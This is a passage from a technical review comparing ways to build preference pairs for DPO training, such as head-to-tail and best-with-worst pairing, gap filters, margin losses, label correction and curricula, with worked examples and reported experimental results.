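*TPO* (2024) compared two rules that each turn a ranking of N text responses into N−1 pairs. One paired the best response with every other, and the other paired each response with the one ranked just below it. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

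| Starting model | Standard DPO baseline | Neighbours in rank | Best with every other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 50.89% | 51.63% | 53.27% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 71.92% | 72.11% | 72.68% |

Both rules use every response and give the same number of pairs, so data utilisation cannot explain the difference between them. Pairing every other response with the best one worked better, by 1.6 and 0.6 points. This fits the evidence that wide gaps and good chosen responses help, although the experiment does not separate their effects. Both rules beat the baseline, which suggests extra pairs can help in mathematics.

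Music projects describe their pairing methods but do not compare them with alternatives. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) takes six samples, pairs each of the best two with each of the worst two, and drops pairs with a small reward gap. *DiffRhythm+* (2025), a song generator, takes the best and worst of each batch. For images, the most relevant experiment is the one by Chen and colleagues on wide and narrow pairs, but it did not include head-to-tail pairing.

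This indirect evidence suggests that a model trained on best-with-worst pairs would do at least as well as one trained on head-to-tail pairs when the candidate set is small, the scorer is reliable and both models train for the same number of steps. Head-to-tail pairing is more likely to do better when prompts are scarce or when the scorer's worst errors are at the top of the ranking. It is unclear which rule's results would vary less between seeds, since no experiment has measured that.

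### Repeated rounds of sampling and training

In iterative DPO, training on one round's pairs changes the model that generates the next round's candidates. If the first round makes the candidates more alike, the same pairing rule will produce pairs whose responses differ less in the second.

In the eight-score example with a scorer error of 0.5, head-to-tail pairing mislabels about 11% of its pairs, offset pairing 2% and best-with-worst pairing almost none. If training halves the spread of the rewards and the scorer does not improve, the mislabeled shares rise to 20%, 15% and 2%. A pairing rule that works in the first round may therefore need a better scorer or fewer pairs in later rounds.

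*BEACON* rebuilds its best-with-worst pairs each round and stops sampling when more responses seem unlikely to help. It tended to need fewer responses on average in later rounds. With head-to-tail pairing, later rounds would then have fewer pairs as well as noisier labels.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study the effects of training over many rounds. They mainly analyse identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method related to DPO whose optimal policy has a simple formula. Each round multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(b · w), where w is the response's average win rate against the sampled responses and b sets the strength of the update.

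If the reference model never changes, this multiplication always starts from the same probabilities, so the effect stays limited. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest model after each round, the advantages accumulate. For example, with b = 1 and a constant lead of 0.1 in win rate, the ratio of one response's probability to another's grows by about 10% per round and is 20 times as large after 30 rounds. When preferences are consistent, the model eventually puts all its probability on a single response. A partly updated reference slows this concentration and prevents it from becoming complete.

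Preferences can also form a cycle, in which response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The model may keep shifting between the three. This is more likely with strong updates, candidates drawn mostly from the current model and a frequently updated reference model. The analysis of DPO finds the same two problems.

Simulations tested the theory over 3,000 rounds on sets of four responses, with preferences based on human ratings. Of these sets, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 had a consistent order. Stronger updates and a more frequently updated reference increased the oscillation in the sets with cycles and the concentration in the consistently ordered sets. The simulations adjusted four probabilities directly instead of training a language model, so they show the direction of the effect but not how many rounds it would take in practice.

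In the theory, sampling more of the compared responses from the top ranks also makes the model favour the best ones more strongly, under certain conditions. The theory assumes independent draws, and ranked pairs do not meet that assumption. Still, best-with-worst pairing favours the top of the ranking more steeply than head-to-tail pairing does, so it could reduce the variety of later candidates sooner, though no experiment has tested this.

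The text-to-speech experiments show that a second round of training can also undo the gains of the first. In one version, Vu and colleagues first trained CosyVoice on chosen responses that began with tokens from Qwen3-TTS and continued with CosyVoice's own. In the second round, they used chosen responses entirely from Qwen3-TTS and generated new rejected responses with the improved CosyVoice. The first round cut the word error rate from 3.91% to 3.19%, but the second raised it to 4.23%, an increase of 1.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.50).

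During the second phase, the likelihood of the rejected speech fell sharply, while that of the chosen speech hardly changed. Vu and colleagues suggest that DPO may have discouraged useful behaviour that the model had just learned, because the new rejected responses came from the improved model. They cannot confirm this, because the chosen speech and the optimiser state changed along with the rejected responses. In the same two-phase training with two other losses, APO-zero and NCA, the error rate barely changed during the second phase.

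## Ways to keep more pairs while limiting noise

The four head-to-tail pairs in the eight-score example have reward gaps of 2.84, 1.70, 0.94 and 0.30, and most of the label noise comes from the last pair. A developer who wants more than the best-with-worst pair can remove doubtful pairs, give them less weight in training, or add them only after the model has learned from clearer ones.

### Filtering by reward gap

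The simplest filter keeps a pair only if its reward gap is above a fixed minimum, as in Khaki and colleagues' RS-DPO method. On a head-to-tail set, this filter removes the innermost pairs first, because an inner pair, such as ranks 4 and 5, can't have a larger gap than the pair around it, ranks 3 and 6. The remaining pairs match the top k responses with the bottom k, working inwards from best and worst, and k varies from prompt to prompt. In the example, a minimum gap of 0.5 leaves three pairs and a minimum of 1 leaves two.

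Suppose the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, as before, and the true gaps match those in the example. Removing the innermost pair then lowers the expected share of flipped labels from 11% to 3%, but also lowers data utilisation from 100% to 75%.

A real filter is less accurate because it acts on noisy scores. With the same scorer, two responses whose true rewards differ by 0.30 still have a 52% chance of scoring at least 0.5 apart, and a quarter of the pairs that pass the filter this way have the wrong label. The minimum gap therefore has to be large compared with the scorer's error, which a developer can estimate by checking how often the scorer agrees with people at different gaps.

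Cardoso and colleagues vary the minimum gap with the quality of the better response. Their judge model graded each transcription out of 1,000, and they applied these rules to all ten pairs from each document:

- If both responses score below 800, drop the pair.
- If the better response scores between 800 and 900, keep the pair only if the gap is at least 400.
- If the better response scores 900 or more, keep the pair only if the gap is at least 200.

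Suppose six transcriptions score 960, 930, 850, 820, 620 and 300. The head-to-tail pairs 960–300 and 930–620 pass, and the innermost pair, 850–820, fails. An inner pair can pass only if quality drops sharply in the middle of the ranking. Cardoso and colleagues justify the first rule by citing Gao and colleagues' research on difficult examples, but Gao and colleagues measured difficulty by the model's loss, which is a weak indicator of response quality.

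Where possible, the filter also kept transcriptions stuck in endless repetition as rejected responses. DPO reduced such repetition in all five models tested, from 1.61% to 0.20% of pages for one model and from 16.13% to 4.03% for another. Transcription scores rose slightly for three models and fell for two. These results measure the whole DPO stage, so they do not show how much the thresholds contributed.

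### Accepting pairs at random, according to their gap

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, replace the fixed minimum with a probability. They accept a pair with probability:

p = exp((Δ − Δmax) / β_rs)

Here Δ is the pair's reward gap, Δmax is the widest gap among the candidates for the same prompt, and β_rs controls how strict the filter is. It is a separate setting from DPO's β. The widest pair always passes. These are the probabilities for the head-to-tail pairs in the example:

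| β_rs | 1–8 | 2–7 | 3–6 | 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 32% | 15% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 10% | 2% | 0.6% |

Occasionally keeping a close pair preserves some variety in the data. But the formula compares gaps only within a prompt, so it is most likely to keep close pairs when all the candidates are of similar quality. If every gap in the example were a tenth as large, the innermost pair would be kept 78% of the time at β_rs = 1, even though its label would be nearly random. Adding a fixed minimum gap would prevent this.

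Ge and colleagues used the filter to teach a shopping assistant, built on Qwen3-8B, when to reason at length before calling a tool such as product search. A response earned one point for the correct call, minus a penalty for each sentence of reasoning. The penalty was larger on prompts the model usually solved.

The model trained with DPO plus an ordinary fine-tuning term made the correct call 89.24% of the time, used 88 tokens on average, and reasoned on 6% of requests. With the same filter and penalty but without that term, accuracy was 63.82%, and the model used 452 tokens and reasoned on every request. Ge and colleagues report that the filter improved efficiency beyond what the penalty and the fine-tuning term achieved, but the filter did not make DPO stable without the fine-tuning term.

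### Pairing by dominance

Some candidate sets have no single ranking because several metrics matter. In voice imitation, one recording may be easier to understand while another sounds more like the target speaker. Adding the scores forces a ranking, but two recordings with similar totals may just have different strengths.

Under the dominance rule in *MimicLM*, the chosen recording must match or beat the rejected one on every metric. The rule also sets minimum improvements. In the first round of DPO, the chosen recording needed a word error rate at least 0.05 lower and had to score at least 0.01 higher on each of two similarity measures. The second round dropped the minimum for word error rate and raised the other two to 0.02.

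If three metrics were unrelated, one response would score higher than the other on all three in a quarter of pairs, or about 7 of the 28 pairs among eight candidates. More pairs would qualify if the metrics tended to agree. The innermost pair of a ranking by total score would usually not qualify, because two responses with nearly equal totals tend to win on different metrics.

Dominance also protects against errors in any one metric. Suppose one response is truly better on all three metrics, but each metric independently gets the order wrong 34% of the time, the error rate for the innermost pair in the earlier example. All three metrics agree on only about a third of such pairs, and the order they agree on is wrong 12% of the time. The protection is weaker if the metrics share a bias.

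After both rounds of DPO, the *MimicLM* model's word error rate fell from 12.80% to 8.25%, and its speaker similarity rose from 0.571 to 0.601. Predicted naturalness fell slightly, from 3.31 to 3.22 out of 5. As with the transcription models, these changes are the effect of DPO as a whole, not of the pairing rule.

### Losses with a required margin

A developer can also keep every pair and change the loss. The general form subtracts a required margin, δ, from the implicit margin:

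L = −log σ(m − δ)

The simplest version uses the same δ for every pair. DPO with an offset (Amini et al., 2024) uses a larger δ for stronger preferences. Each pair's weight in the gradient becomes σ(δ − m), so pairs with stronger preferences start with more weight, instead of every pair starting at 1/2 as in standard DPO.

If δ equals the reward gap, the four head-to-tail pairs in the example start with weights of 0.94, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.57. The innermost pair's share of the total weight falls only from 25% to 19%. The weights move further apart during training. Once every pair has an implicit margin of 1, the outermost pair has a weight of 0.86 and the innermost 0.33. Even so, the innermost pair's loss keeps falling after its margin passes 0.30, and a flipped label still pushes the model in the wrong direction.

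Multiplying each pair's ordinary DPO loss by its reward gap has a stronger effect. At the start of training, the innermost pair then has 5% of the total weight and the outermost pair has 49%.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* compares these losses with a method that does not need scores. An annotator picks which of two preference pairs has the greater contrast between its chosen and rejected responses. During training, the model's implicit margin on the weaker pair becomes the required margin for the stronger one. To keep training stable, the method caps this margin and calculates it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

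The paper tested Llama models on UltraFeedback, using the dataset's scores to simulate annotators. It reports that versions of the new method beat ordinary DPO, a fixed margin of 1 and margins taken directly from the scores, at recognising preferred responses and at writing them. A version that represented every preference equally classified more of the weak preferences correctly, while one that included strong preferences more often produced better responses. The paper concludes that learning weak preferences at the expense of strong ones can make a model's writing worse, which fits the earlier evidence on near-ties.

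Head-to-tail pairing would suit this method because its pairs are nested, so the ranking alone shows which pair is stronger. Offset pairs such as 1–5 and 2–6 are not nested, so the ranking does not settle which is stronger. Within a prompt, the innermost head-to-tail pair would only set the margin for the others, and the model would never train on that pair's doubtful label. The paper did not test comparisons built from head-to-tail pairs.

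### Reversing doubtful labels

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, let training reverse a label that seems wrong. Their method uses the implicit margin of the model in training as evidence. It first standardises the margin as z = (m − μ)/s, where μ and s are a running mean and standard deviation over recent batches. It then computes three values for each pair:

- Clean: a + z/τ₁
- Flipped: b − z/τ₁
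- Tied: c − |z|/τ₂

The constants a, b and c set the initial preference for each case, and τ₁ and τ₂ control how quickly the evidence outweighs them. A softmax turns the three values into weights that add up to one. The corrected loss is the weighted average of three losses:

- −log σ(m) for a clean label, which is the ordinary DPO loss
- −log σ(−m) for a flipped label, which trains in the opposite direction
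- log(1 + e^|m|) for a tie, which is lowest when the margin is zero

Training uses ordinary DPO during a warm-up period, then mixes in the corrected loss, which has more influence when one of the three weights is clearly the largest.

The method's responses won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The next-best method averaged 55.5%. In its worst combination, the method won 41.2%. A reward model judged most of these comparisons. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the method won 56.75% on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.25% on Vicuna, a set of 80 questions.

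The experiment whose data most resembled head-to-tail pairs replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with ties, meaning pairs whose two responses had equal scores. As the share of ties rose from 0 to 30%, the method's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. This is encouraging for a dataset in which one in four pairs has close scores.

However, the tie loss seems to contribute little. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the tie loss lowered the average win rate on four benchmarks from 58.97% to 57.56%, while removing the reversed loss lowered the win rate to 51.62%. On a separate dataset with several annotators per pair, the average tie weight was 0.08 for unanimous pairs and only 0.10 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

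A close pair may end up reversed instead of neutralised. Suppose the average implicit margin is 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the innermost head-to-tail pair has a margin of 0.2. Its standardised margin is −0.8, which counts as evidence of a flip even though the raw margin is slightly positive and so matches the label. With equal constants and τ₁ = τ₂ = 1, the weights would be 0.71 for flipped and 0.14 for each of the other cases. Different constants could change this outcome.

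Pairs that are hard for the model carry a similar risk. If a model cannot do a sum, its margin may favour the wrong answer, and the method could then reverse a correct label. Cho, Ahn and Yun acknowledge that early mistakes can reinforce themselves, and use the warm-up and gradual correction to limit this. When they deliberately swapped 5% of labels, the average weight for flipped pairs was 0.265, and it rose to 0.470 when they swapped 30%. The method responds to wrong labels, but the weights are far above the swapped shares and do not estimate how many labels are wrong.

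### Training on wide pairs first

Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-DPO++*, change the order in which an image model sees its pairs. Training begins with pairs that are far apart in the ranking and gradually adds closer ones. With N ranked images and B stages, stage k adds the pairs whose rank distance d satisfies:

(N − 1)(B − k)/B < d ≤ (N − 1)(B − k + 1)/B

With eight images and five stages, the head-to-tail pairs 1–8, 2–7 and 3–6 would enter at stages 1, 2 and 3, and the innermost pair, 4–5, would enter at stage 5. Offset pairs are all four ranks apart, so they would all enter at stage 3 and could not be ordered by rank gap.

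In their experiments, Croitoru and colleagues sorted pairs by difference in score instead of rank and excluded pairs below a minimum difference. The first four stages lasted 400 steps each, and the last lasted 8,400. Earlier pairs stayed in the training set, so the last stage, which made up 84% of training, used a mixture of all the pairs.

The table gives results, averaged over three runs, for a fast image generator trained on prompts about animals. Curriculum-DPO changes only the data, while Curriculum-DPO++ also starts with a small number of trainable parameters and adds more at each stage.

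| Method | Match with prompt | Aesthetics | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.7243 | 6.0490 | 0.2912 |
| DPO | 0.7502 | 6.4741 | 0.2990 |
| Curriculum-DPO | 0.7548 | 6.6417 | 0.3237 |
| Curriculum-DPO++ | 0.7603 | 6.7065 | 0.3241 |

The methods ranked in the same order on a second set of prompts. All of them trained for 10,000 steps, so the curriculum's advantage did not come from longer training, but the minimum score difference may explain part of it. The same automatic scorers ranked the training images and graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect how those scorers rate images more than what people prefer.

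A curriculum delays label noise but doesn't remove it. By the final stage, the wide pairs may have implicit margins around 2, and so a DPO weight of 0.12. A close pair introduced at that stage with a margin of zero has a weight of 0.5, about four times as much. Doubtful labels could therefore have the most influence at the end of training. Lowering the learning rate over time, or keeping the minimum score difference, would limit this.

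### Why the widest gap may not make the best pair

Wide pairs have reliable labels, but their responses often differ in style as well as quality, so the model learns the differences in style too.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure that takes this into account, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = (σ(Δ) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here Δ is the reward gap, and e is the edit distance, which is the fewest tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other. The term p is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. The measure is high when the two responses differ a lot in quality but little in other ways.

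Suppose the outermost head-to-tail pair, with a gap of 2.84, has an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 100. Its DCRM is 0.00089. If the second pair, with a gap of 1.70, has half the edit distance and half the log-probability difference, its DCRM is 0.00138, so it ranks higher. The innermost pair would rank above the outermost one only if the combined distance between its two responses were about one-sixth as large.

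Huang and Goyal sampled five responses per prompt, calculated DCRM for every possible pair and kept the pair with the highest value. They compared this method with pairing the best and worst of the same five responses. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, another test of instruction following.

| Trained model | Source of responses | AlpacaEval, best with worst | AlpacaEval, highest DCRM | Arena-Hard, best with worst | Arena-Hard, highest DCRM |
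|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Itself | 22.80 | 24.77 | 18.88 | 20.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B | 19.43 | 21.73 | 16.03 | 16.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 22.36 | 22.41 | 16.67 | 16.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 15.49 | 17.42 | 10.42 | 10.99 |

Three of the four comparisons show gains of about two points on AlpacaEval, but Llama 2 barely improved when it trained on its own responses. Huang and Goyal suggest that these responses were already so similar that no choice of pair could reduce the differences much. For Llama 3.2's own responses, the DCRM pairs had a 15% smaller reward gap on average, an 18% smaller edit distance and a 47% smaller log-probability difference. A slightly smaller reward gap can be worth accepting if it makes the two responses much more alike.

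Across many training sets, average DCRM correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Those sets also differed in which models wrote the responses, and the trained model's own responses tended to have the highest DCRM, so some of the correlation may come from the benefits of on-policy data.

The evidence for each part of the formula is uneven. When Huang and Goyal ignored the reward gap and picked the most similar responses, Llama 2's AlpacaEval score fell from 22.41% to 14.81%. Leaving out the edit distance raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.41% to 24.04% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 16.07% to 14.61%. The log-probability term also seems to conflict with Cai and colleagues' finding that rejected responses work better when the reference model considers them unlikely.

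DCRM has no term for the scorer's error, which matters for close pairs. If the two responses in the innermost pair differ by only five tokens and have a log-probability difference of 2, the pair's DCRM is 0.0093, ten times that of the outermost pair. Selection by DCRM would favor the innermost pair even if its reward gap of 0.30 were due to chance, so a developer who uses DCRM on a large candidate set should also set a minimum reward gap. The published procedure keeps one pair per prompt, so it uses no more of the candidate set than best-with-worst pairing does.

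### What each method needs

| Method | Information needed | Settings to tune | Innermost head-to-tail pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap | Scores with meaningful differences | The minimum | Drops out if the gap is small |
| Gap that varies with quality | Scores comparable across prompts | Quality levels and gaps | Drops out unless quality falls sharply mid-ranking |
| Random acceptance | Scores with meaningful differences | β_rs | Rarely passes if the scores are well spread |
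| Dominance | Several metrics | Minimum gain on each | Usually drops out |
| Margin based on the gap | Scores with meaningful differences | Scale of the margin | Stays, with less influence |
| Margin based on a weaker pair | A ranking, if the pairs are nested | Largest allowed margin | Sets the margin for other pairs |
| Label correction | Labelled pairs only | Constants and strength of correction | Stays, but training may reverse it |
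| Wide pairs first | A ranking | Number and length of stages | Enters last |
| Highest DCRM | Scores and reference-model probabilities | Scale of the scores | Wins only if the responses are very similar |

Which of these options will work depends on the scorer. A reward model trained only on comparisons can be used to require a minimum score gap between responses to the same prompt, but not to require that the chosen response score at least 900.

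These methods also depend on the scale of the scores. If a developer switches to a reward model whose scores are ten times as large, a minimum gap of 0.5 removes far fewer pairs, and random acceptance at the same β_rs keeps few pairs besides the one with the widest gap. In DCRM, σ(Δ) would be close to 1 for most pairs, so the formula would mostly select the two most similar responses. The developer has to rescale the scores or tune these settings again.

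When people rank responses without scoring them, a developer can use only the methods that work from labels or a ranking, such as training on the outer pairs first or dropping the innermost pair from every prompt. But a ranking does not show how far apart the two middle responses are, so applying the same rule to every prompt will discard some useful pairs and keep some doubtful ones.
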